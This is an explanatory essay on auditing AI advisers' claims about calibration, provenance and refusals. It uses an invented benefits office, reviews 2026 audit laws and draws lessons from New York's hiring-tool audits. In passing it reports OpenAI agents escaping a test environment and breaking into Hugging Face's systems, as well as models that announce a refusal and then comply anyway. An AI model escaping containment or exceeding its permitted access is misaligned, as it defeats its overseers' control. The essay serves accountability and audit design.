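# Accountability for AI recommendations: auditing claims about calibration, provenance and refusals

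## What an AI recommendation claims, and who can check it

An AI recommendation is a conclusion or course of action that an AI system proposes to a person, who then decides what to do. Clinics, banks and public agencies use such systems. Many now run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and controls its settings, whether or not it built the underlying model. *Computer Says No* (2021), a study of organisations that rely on algorithmic advice, treats accountability as an obligation to explain and justify. Several people and organisations have this obligation at once, both to outside bodies and to colleagues.

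An explanation does little to meet an obligation to be accountable if nobody else can check it. Operators usually accompany an AI recommendation with statements about how sure the system is, what its advice is based on, and why it sometimes gives none. These are factual claims, and any of them can be false even when the recommendation looks sensible.

### An invented benefits adviser

Consider an invented benefits office that rents a language model from the company that developed it and builds an adviser for its caseworkers. A caseworker enters an applicant's household, income and savings. The adviser returns "eligible" or "not eligible" with a confidence figure and a citation to a rule, or else a message that it cannot make a recommendation. The office, as operator, makes three claims about it:

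- recommendations that the adviser gives at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time;
- each recommendation cites the rule it rests on;
- the adviser abstains only when its confidence is below 60%.

The 90% claim is about calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the system is right. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, add that the match has to hold "over the relevant reference class", meaning the cases the statement covers. They imagine two organisations that each report 95% confidence in the safety of their systems. Statements made with that confidence prove correct about 95% of the time at one organisation and 65% at the other, but a reader would see the same number in both reports. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A system that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is well calibrated but not very helpful. Because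 calibration is a property of a set of answers, the invented adviser can get one applicant wrong at 90% confidence without disproving the office's claim, which implies one error in ten.

The citation claim concerns provenance, which covers the sources a recommendation cites and the model, version and data that produced it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that a deployed system usually contains several models inside a chain of data collection, infrastructure and other automated systems, so the text of an answer is a poor guide to its origin. The invented office has promised only the citation, but "rests on" is hard to satisfy, because the adviser could correctly quote a real rule that played no part in the answer. The office has promised nothing about the model's version, although an update by the developer could change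 the adviser's answers even if the office changed none of its settings.

### Refusal and abstention

The 60% claim concerns non-answers, cases where the system gives no usable recommendation, whatever the reason. A refusal is a non-answer caused by a rule or trained behaviour that blocks the answer. An abstention is a non-answer caused by the system's reported confidence being too low. Some non-answers are neither, such as when a server fails or an application form lacks a date of birth.

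Researchers do not use "abstention" and "refusal" consistently. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, applies "abstention" to every refusal to answer, including refusals over potential harm. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, use the same broad sense but separate three causes: an ambiguous or incomplete query, a question beyond the model's knowledge, and a conflict with safety or other human values. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) makes a distinction closer to what an auditor needs, between refusals in which the model should not answer and those in which it cannot, for instance because information is missing.

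Refusals and abstentions need separate names because auditors need different evidence to check them. For a refusal, an auditor needs the rule and must decide whether it covers the case. For an abstention, the auditor needs the confidence figure the system computed and the threshold in force at the time. The message on the caseworker's screen shows neither the figure nor the threshold.

The reason a model gives for not answering may be wrong. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts non-answers by their stated justification, which may be a lack of capability, the provider's rules, the wrongness of the request, or nothing at all. It separately assesses whether the model did what the user asked, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the material anyway. A model's stated uncertainty is no more reliable. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in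 Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that a prompt offering "unknown" as an answer can itself produce abstentions that have little to do with what the model knows.

Suppose the invented office adds a rule that sends every applicant with a disputed residence status to a specialist team, and the adviser displays its usual message, "not confident enough to advise". The caseworker will record an abstention, although it was a refusal. If the adviser's confidence was 80%, the office's public claim that the adviser abstains "only below 60%" is false. The claim also doesn't commit the office to abstaining whenever confidence is below 60%, so a recommendation at 40% confidence would not violate it.

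### Internal policy

The residence rule belongs to the adviser's internal policy, which consists of the instructions, filters, thresholds and routing rules that shape answers and that users do not see. In a language-model product, much of this policy is in the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *AISPA* that the system prompt specifies what the model should say, what it should refuse and whose interests it should put first, yet companies rarely disclose it to the public or to regulators. Lin and colleagues accept part of the case for secrecy, since a hidden prompt is harder to attack and may contain design work that a company wants to protect. These are much stronger reasons against publishing the prompt than against showing it to an auditor in confidence.

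Several organisations may have written parts of a model's system prompt. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, describe how the model's developer writes the first instructions, and the operator and other software firms add their own. Each typically sees only its own contribution, and the end user sees none of the text. Asking the model does not solve this, because some providers instruct it to keep the prompt secret. Neumann and colleagues cite a prompt that Microsoft suggests to customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, under which the model declines to discuss its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". They regard a model's replies about its own prompt as unreliable.

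Some developers publish policy for their own products. Anthropic's *System prompts* page reproduces the prompts behind the web and mobile versions of its Claude models, and notes that updates to them do not apply to the programming interface through which other organisations use Claude. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, promises transparency about the important rules in its "first-party, direct-to-consumer products". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also cites a commitment never to use system messages in such products to compromise objectivity intentionally, and acknowledges that such commitments go beyond directly measurable behaviour. None of this covers the invented benefits adviser, whose prompt the office wrote itself.

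### What each party can observe

In its document on how Claude should behave, Anthropic calls the companies and individuals that build on its models "operators" and notes that they often do not monitor conversations in real time. Others call them "deployers". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain in which each member keeps what it knows about risks to itself, most likely for commercial reasons, so the end user never learns it.

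| Party, and its place in the invented example | Usually observes | Usually does not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: the company that rents out the language model | The model's internals, versions and training data | The office's case files and final decisions |
| Operator: the benefits office | Its own instructions and thresholds; total counts; logs of inputs and outputs, if it keeps them | The model's internals and training data |
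| Professional user: the caseworker | The recommendation, confidence figure and citation in that caseworker's own cases | Internal policy, colleagues' cases, totals |
| Person affected: the applicant | The office's decision and any reasons in the letter | The recommendation and its confidence; perhaps that an AI system took part at all |
| External auditor: a party outside the office that tests its claims and reports on them | Whatever access it obtains, from test inputs and outputs up to logs and settings | Whatever the office or the developer withholds |
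| Regulator: the public body that supervises the office | Documents and logs that it asks for | Daily operation; records that it does not know exist |

Nobody in the table sees everything, and Vadlamani and colleagues make the same point about AI systems in general. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) lists what an organisation such as the operator can see when it rents a model that the vendor hosts. The organisation controls its own case data and may be able to log inputs and outputs. It cannot see the model's internals or the intermediate steps behind an answer, and the vendor may update the model. The invented office may therefore be passing on a developer's assurance about provenance that it cannot itself confirm.

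But only the operator has the evidence for most of what the three claims assert. A caseworker in the invented office who has received twenty recommendations at 90% confidence should expect two errors if the calibration claim is true, and four if the adviser is right only 80% of the time. Even at 80%, though, chance would produce two errors or fewer about one time in five. The caseworker would also have to know which recommendations were wrong, and if an applicant accepts a mistaken rejection, nothing records the error. Only someone with the full count of recommendations, matched to correct outcomes, can tell whether the adviser is right 90% or 80% of the time.

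A calibration figure also depends on which cases the operator leaves out. Suppose an office finds that 850 of its 1,000 recommendations at 90% confidence were right. Staff then exclude 60 of the errors because the applicants' files were incomplete. That leaves 850 right out of 940, so the office can publish a figure of 90%. The exclusion may be defensible, but an outsider who sees only the published figure cannot know about it.

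Products on public sale attract some independent attention. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists user reports, outside research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, and observes that a system used only internally generates none of these signals. The paper is about AI companies that use their most advanced systems in-house, but its reasoning also applies to an AI adviser that only a benefits office's employees can open, since journalists and researchers cannot try it.

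An operator may be the only party able to observe how its system performs and still not have checked. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and report the same 94% accuracy. One introduced the system by a randomised rollout, logs every case in which a clinician overrides it, and keeps records that an independent party could examine. The other has only the accuracy figure. Both hospitals may be telling the truth, but only the first could show it to a sceptic. Srivastava and Sah hold that evidence is not verifiable if only the organisation itself attests to it. However, the first hospital still keeps its own records, so they help a sceptic only if the hospital cannot alter them undetected.

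### What an audit is

An audit tests a claim against evidence and reports the result to others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it more fully as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The paper uses "verification" for the narrower act of confirming a specific claim, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. It also proposes that each audit include an assurance level, a grade of how much confidence its conclusion deserves.

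That confidence depends heavily on the auditor's access. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see inside the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as the minimum, because it lets the auditor choose the inputs and so test situations that have not yet arisen. In the invented office, the auditor would submit made-up applicants and read the adviser's replies. This would not reveal the threshold setting, or how many real applicants received no recommendation last year. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, want auditors to have access to the model's internals too, along with what they call outside-the-box access, meaning documentation, data, deployment details and the company's own test findings. For the benefits adviser, outside-the-box access matters more, since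 thresholds and case counts are not in the model.

Outside investigators' access can be limited even after a serious incident. After AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

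Brundage and colleagues write about companies that develop the most capable models, not those that only deploy them. They argue that an audit of a company further down the chain would be fully credible only if the model it builds on had also been audited. That seems too strict for calibration, because an auditor can compare the benefits adviser's stated confidence with correct answers no matter who built the model. The condition makes more sense for provenance, where the office depends on what the developer tells it.

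Benchmarks and explanations can both be mistaken for audits. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which developers typically run before release. Vadlamani and colleagues consider it a narrow view of a deployed system, and one that companies can engineer, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions tests. An auditor would learn nothing about the invented office's thresholds or citations from the rented model's high score on benefits-law questions. An explanation is an account of why a system made a particular recommendation. It may satisfy the applicant, but an auditor has to treat it as a further claim to test.

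A certificate records that a system met some standard on some date. It may well follow from an audit. Lin and colleagues, for example, propose that independent reviewers examine system prompts before deployment and certify those that pass. But a certificate can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire when those conditions change. If the invented office passed an audit in March and raised its abstention threshold from 60% to 70% in April, its certificate would still be on the website in May, next to a claim that was no longer true.

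## Who carries out the audit and who controls its report

How much an auditor can see and publish depends on who employs it and what legal powers it has. Someone would have to notice that the invented benefits office had raised its threshold in April. The office's own staff would know the same day, but they are the least free to tell the public. An outside firm would know only if its contract required the office to report changes, and a journalist might never find out.

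### Five kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Can see | Can compel | Can publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Logs, settings and staff, as far as management allows | Whatever management will enforce | What management approves | The operator |
| Independent model validators, as in banks | Model documents, test data and results | Changes before approval, if the organisation grants that power | Very little; reports go to senior management and supervisors | The operator |
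| Hired outside firm | What the contract grants | Nothing beyond the contract | What the contract permits | Usually the operator |
| Public authority | Records within its legal powers | Documents and answers | Usually its own report, within confidentiality law | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry |
| Uninvited researcher or journalist | Public products, published documents, leaks | Nothing | Anything, at some legal risk | A university, charity or news outlet |

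An internal team at the invented office could check the 90% claim against the full case records, but it would report to the managers who made the claim. Brundage and colleagues accept that internal audit units can be partly separate from product teams, but consider them too dependent to give credible assurance on their own.

Banks have a stricter arrangement called independent model validation. Before a bank relies on a model to set credit limits, for example, staff who neither built the model nor use it test its assumptions and results. They can recommend restrictions or withhold approval. These validators are still employees, so their independence depends on a separate line of reporting and on the bank's external supervisors, who can examine their work. A validation unit in a benefits office would be no more independent than any other internal team if no external supervisor could examine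 its work.

A hired firm sees what its contract allows, and an operator cannot grant access it does not have. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, notes that most employers lease these tools. Neither the employer nor its auditor can usually inspect the vendor's software or training data. The invented office would have the same difficulty with its rented model. A hired firm can, however, withhold a favourable conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, in line with existing standards for financial auditors.

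A public authority can demand documents by law and does not depend on the operator for business, but it has to know what to ask for. New York City's government relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A tool that an agency leaves off its list may therefore never be reviewed.

Uninvited researchers and journalists choose their own questions and need nobody's approval to publish. However, testing a product may breach its terms of service, and Brundage and colleagues warn that researchers may hold back for fear of a suspended account or a lawsuit. They propose a safe harbour, legal protection for people who test in good faith, disclose their findings responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Hired auditors may need protection too. A company could sue over an honest report that lowered its share price, and a small audit firm might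 turn down the riskiest systems to avoid such a lawsuit. The protection has to be narrow, because a loosely drafted safe harbour could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm the audit covered.

Only caseworkers can open the invented adviser, so a safe harbour would do little for anyone investigating it. A journalist would have to work from applicants' letters, public records requests and whatever a caseworker was willing to disclose.

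### Independence and payment

An auditor whose fee depends on a favourable finding is compromised. A fixed fee is better, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that she has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

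Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards against this pressure. Auditors would disclose financial ties in public registers and keep auditing separate from consulting. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, and other team members would declare any they hold. Audit firms would also avoid depending on one client for a material share of their revenue. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. This may be impractical for firms that audit frontier developers (companies whose models are at or near the state of the art), because there are only a handful of them. Firms that audit ordinary operators, such as benefits offices and banks, have far more potential clients and could probably meet the limit.

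Cooling-off periods would apply to people who move between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction. But few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked at the companies in question. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could take on a narrow technical task as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit. They recognise that this person might then lead in name only while the subcontractor does all the real work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

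Developers and evaluators mostly negotiate their contracts privately, and sometimes the public does not learn who the evaluator was. A company can therefore look for the auditor that accepts the weakest terms. Standard terms would set a minimum of access, independence and reporting for everyone. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has drafted a first standard, AEF-1. It prohibits payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing, which at least lets outsiders compare those terms with a standard.

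None of this changes who pays for the audit. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the present arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool that funds evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They do not yet recommend any of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

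Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, which gives them a reason to audit carefully, but only for mistakes that lead to claims. If an applicant accepts a mistaken rejection by the invented adviser, the insurer pays nothing and has little reason to fund a search for such mistakes. A pool of auditors run by a public body seems a better fit for a benefits office, provided the office does not choose which auditor the pool sends.

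The last safeguard is a body that audits the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit for AI modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The non-profit would set standards, accredit auditors, fine them and revoke their credentials. It could check an audit by giving a different auditor the same access and seeing whether it reached the same result. To limit capture, the body would have several sources of funding and draw a significant part of its board from outside the AI and auditing industries.

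Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have an interest in more auditing, so readers may want to discount the paper's case for expanding the audit market. Readers don't have the same reason to discount its proposals for revenue limits, cooling-off periods and inspections, which would constrain the contributors' own employers.

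### The rules in late 2026

Some of the new American rules require an audit, while others only regulate auditors. California's two laws, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, are in the second group. Mondaq's guide to them (2026) explains that neither requires a company to undergo an audit.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers or conducts a "covered" AI audit in California to register with the state first. Registered auditors may not take on work where a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the matter under audit. Licensed accountants in good standing count as meeting some of the independence and reporting requirements. That is reasonable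 for independence, but an accountant's licence is not evidence of skill in testing language models.

The law also prescribes what a report must contain:

- the audit's scope and objectives;
- its results, with supporting documentation;
- measures to remedy any deficiencies;
- whether the company adhered to its internal safety standards;
- the audit's limitations;
- a signed and dated statement of compliance.

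Brundage and colleagues ask for much of the same. They would add the auditor's reasoning, an explicit assurance level, and the reason for anything left out of scope, including any refusal of access. These additions matter for the benefits adviser because "complies" is a poor summary of a finding that the adviser was right 87% of the time in a sample that excluded incomplete files because the office would not release them.

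SB 813 adds voluntary audits by state-credentialed auditors, known as independent verification organisations. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that the company underwent such an audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This possible legal benefit gives companies a reason to pay for an audit.

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq's guide gives two dates for when the auditor registry opens, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also calls for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including independently verifying frontier companies' risk assessments and placing auditors inside those companies.

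Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on access, retention and publication, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (2026). The coalition is an advocacy group that offered input on the bill's wording. The audits support developers' wider duty to publish and update a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Virginia has so far only directed a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license auditors.

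Under Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, the kind that the invented office rents. If the documents are not enough to establish whether a provider complies, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Providers can also sign a voluntary code of practice. Brundage and colleagues note that signatories accept independent external evaluation, but only as far as they can find qualified assessors. This exception is large because the field has few assessors.

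President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. Mondaq's commentary on the accord (2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees both sets of reports. The one-page text does not specify who counts as independent, how auditors should test, or whether anyone must publish the results, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

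| Rule | Requires an audit? | Regulates auditors? | Bearing on calibration, provenance and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | No | Yes: registration, independence, report contents | Only where state law requires the controls behind a claim |
| California SB 813 | No | Yes: a voluntary credential | The same limit applies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly, for frontier developers | Partly: access, retention and publication | Perhaps refusals of catastrophically dangerous requests |
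| EU AI Act and code of practice | At the Commission's decision, or by signing the code | Barely | Provenance in part, since providers must document models and summarise training data |
| White House accord | No legal duty | No | Perhaps refusals of dangerous requests, as part of a company's controls |

California's law covers only audits that assess controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". The invented office chose to claim that its adviser is right 90% of the time, so unless some state law required controls on accuracy, a firm could probably check that claim in California without registering. The Illinois law and the accord concern frontier developers, so they would not apply to the office. None of these rules would require the office to let an outsider test its three claims.

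### How a required audit can fail

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated employment decision tools, software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, employers that use such a tool have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on their websites and notify candidates. Researchers have therefore had three years to study the results.

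The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though only as a rule of thumb, and the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

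In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and candidate notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had published a report, also about 5%. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other sectors may differ.

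The 95% of employers with no audit report may not all have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use identical software and only one of them need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use, and no outsider can check that decision. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing report may mean a violation, a tool outside the law's scope or no tool at all.

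The hypothetical benefits office could escape a law designed this way just as easily, by saying that its caseworkers give the adviser's recommendation no more weight than the applicant's file.

The reports that employers did publish were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test, yet people in the audit industry said in interviews for a companion study that many tools, if not most, fail that test. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers suppressed bad results, but employers had a clear incentive to do so. The city can fine them at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a federal regulator or a rejected candidate bring a much more expensive case.

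Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The city keeps no central collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers and auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two years to see whether a tool had become fairer.

Missing data was a more serious problem. Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and Gerchick and colleagues show that tools with acceptable published ratios could often fall below 0.8 if the calculation included these people. Suppose that, in the example above, another 20 women left the question about sex blank and the tool rejected them all. The published impact ratio for women would still be 0.8, but the true ratio would be about 0.67, because the tool would have selected 40 out of 120 women.

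The auditors could produce such figures without breaking any rules. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains, the city's rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also exclude some historical data, as long as the report discloses the choice.

Enforcement was weak too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection depends on complaints, and the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the department examined 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's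 staff identified at least 17 potential cases in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The 17 are potential violations, and one employer may account for several, so the figures do not give an error rate. They do suggest that the department's reviewers had not looked very hard. The reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The failed calls also make the lack of complaints hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024, but to complain, a candidate had to realise that a tool was in use, suspect a violation and then reach the right office. The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

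People who support AI audits disagree about what a legal duty achieves. Bauer-Kahan believes that strong requirements can stop companies from testing merely for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects organisations to do the minimum the law requires. New York's experience fits his prediction, but it is poor evidence against a stricter law, because Local Law 144 let employers decide whether it applied to them, set no standard for the result and relied on complaints for enforcement. A law that listed the covered systems and sent every report to a public register would at least make clear who had failed to comply.

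### Who controls publication

An auditor may do the work well and still have no right to share its findings. This problem is common, and New York's unpublished audits are an extreme case. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI could redact the investigators' report.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific offer in September 2026. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that outside evaluators working within Anthropic would have the right to publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but Amodei said that it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

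Evaluators and academics have objected to the right to redact. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month urging companies to rely on evaluators with full editorial control. The signatories also suggested that each company admit several evaluation groups, which would make it harder for one compliant evaluator to determine what the public is told.

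Chiodo's position is probably too strict. An audit may find a way to bypass a safeguard, and publishing it would help attackers before the company could fix the fault. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that obtained them could train a model to answer them. If companies had no protection for sensitive material, they would most likely show auditors less of it.

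But companies tend to overstate what the need for secrecy justifies. It can justify removing a passage from a report, but seldom hiding the fact that a passage was removed, who removed it and why. Brundage and colleagues propose that the audit record include, where appropriate, the company's objections and the auditor's answers, and that disputes over redaction go to arbitration. The board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. The public would receive a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

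Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage work offers a partial precedent. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed an unredacted version of a relevant document and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. This gives readers more than the company's word, although Anthropic had invited METR to do the review. Amodei's promise needs a similar check, because a company could call almost any internal threshold "proprietary", including one that contradicted a public claim. Someone who has read both versions, and whom the company cannot dismiss, would have to decide whether the company's reason for a redaction was genuine.

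Very little about the invented benefits office's three claims needs to be secret. The adviser's accuracy at 90% confidence can be reported as two counts, which reveal nothing about any applicant or the model's design. The share of citations that support the advice is equally harmless. An applicant who knew the exact wording of the rule on disputed residence status might be able to avoid the specialist team, so the office could fairly ask the auditor to leave the wording out. The auditor could still report that such a rule exists, how many applicants it affected, and that their caseworkers saw a message about low confidence. If the office wanted those facts removed too, the auditor could refuse and record the request and the reasons for refusing it in the report.

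## Turning a claim into a test and listing the evidence

An auditor with good access and the right to publish still needs a claim that evidence could contradict. If the invented benefits office said only that its adviser was "highly accurate", it could defend that claim after almost any result. "Right 90% of the time at 90% confidence" is much better, but the office could still wait for the results before deciding which cases count and who judges whether a recommendation was right.

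### The parts of a testable claim

To make a claim testable, the operator and the auditor have to write down:

- the cases it covers;
- the standard of truth, meaning how they will decide whether an answer was right;
- the measure and its tolerance, meaning how far the result may miss the claimed figure before the claim counts as false;
- the version of the system and the dates;
- how non-answers enter the count.

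The standard of truth is often the hardest part of a test to settle. If the test used the invented office's final decisions, a mistaken recommendation would count as correct whenever a caseworker followed it, and caseworkers see the recommendation before they decide. Appeal rulings are more independent, but they exist only for applicants who appealed. The safest standard is probably a fresh decision by specialists who have the whole file but not the recommendation, though it is also the most expensive.

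Scoring rules can affect a model's score as much as its answers do. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored the same output from one model on a set of school maths problems, changing only the filter that picks out the final answer. The score rose from 23% to 57%. This was one model on one task, but an auditor who had not fixed the filter in advance could have reported either figure.

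The version has to cover more than the model's name, because a product's behaviour can change while the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". It can happen when someone relaxes a filter, reroutes some users or updates the documents the model uses. So for the benefits adviser, the version includes the system prompt, the thresholds, the routing rules and the edition of the benefits rules.

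An adviser's reported accuracy can depend on how the office counts non-answers. Suppose the adviser receives 1,000 applications, makes 900 recommendations and gets 810 of them right. Its accuracy is 90% if the office leaves out the non-answers and 81% if it counts them as failures. Either figure is fair, provided the office states which one it is using and publishes the number of non-answers.

Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which researchers commit to their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they know the results. They also want auditors to choose their own metrics, since a company could otherwise pick a test it expects to pass. An operator can still narrow its promise while making it precise, so the auditor should print the public wording beside the testable version to show readers what the operator dropped.

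### The adviser's three claims, rewritten

The invented office and its auditor might agree on these terms:

| Part | "Right 90% of the time at 90% confidence" | "Cites the rule it rests on" | "Abstains only below 60% confidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Every recommendation at 88% to 92% confidence, including those with incomplete files | Every recommendation, at any confidence | Every case in which a caseworker saw "not confident enough to advise" |
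| Standard of truth | Two specialists decide from the file without seeing the recommendation; a third settles disagreements | A specialist confirms that the rule was in force and supports the advice; the advice changes when the auditor changes the rule | The confidence figure, threshold and cause that the system logged at the time |
| Measure and tolerance | Between 87% and 93% right | At least 98% pass both checks | No case at 60% or above, and none with another cause |
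| Version and dates | Release 4.2, October to December 2025 | The same | The same |
| Non-answers | Left out of the percentage; published as a count for each cause | The same | A refusal or fault that shows this message counts as a violation |

The three-point tolerance in the calibration claim is a judgement about how large an error must be to matter. It is separate from sampling error, the chance variation in measured calibration that shrinks as the auditor checks more cases.

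The auditor can test whether a recommendation "rests on" the cited rule by changing that rule. Suppose the savings limit is 16,000 and an applicant has 14,000. The auditor could lower the limit to 12,000 in a test copy of the rules and resubmit the application. If the adviser still returned "eligible" and cited the altered rule, its answer did not rest on that rule. The office might prefer to claim only that the cited rule supports the recommendation, which would be easier to meet.

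Because the third claim contains the word "only", a single abstention at 80% confidence would refute it. Proving it is harder. An auditor can check every logged abstention and report a complete count, but one who finds no violations in a sample still has to work out how many could remain in the rest.

### The rule of three and the Pieces Technologies case

Suppose that violations occur independently, each case having the same probability *p* of being one. The chance that *n* cases contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

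(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An auditor who draws 300 abstentions at random and finds no violations can report with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%.

Testing a claim of a much lower error rate requires a much larger sample. Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a language model generates. If the rate is per summary, then by the rule of three an auditor would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If the auditor found one,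 the sample would need to be about 474,000.

Texas investigated Pieces and settled with it in 2024. The Texas Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), describes the advertised metrics as "likely inaccurate" and notes that at least four major Texas hospitals were supplying patient data to the product. It gives no error rate measured by the investigators, so the settlement leaves the true rate unknown. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately.

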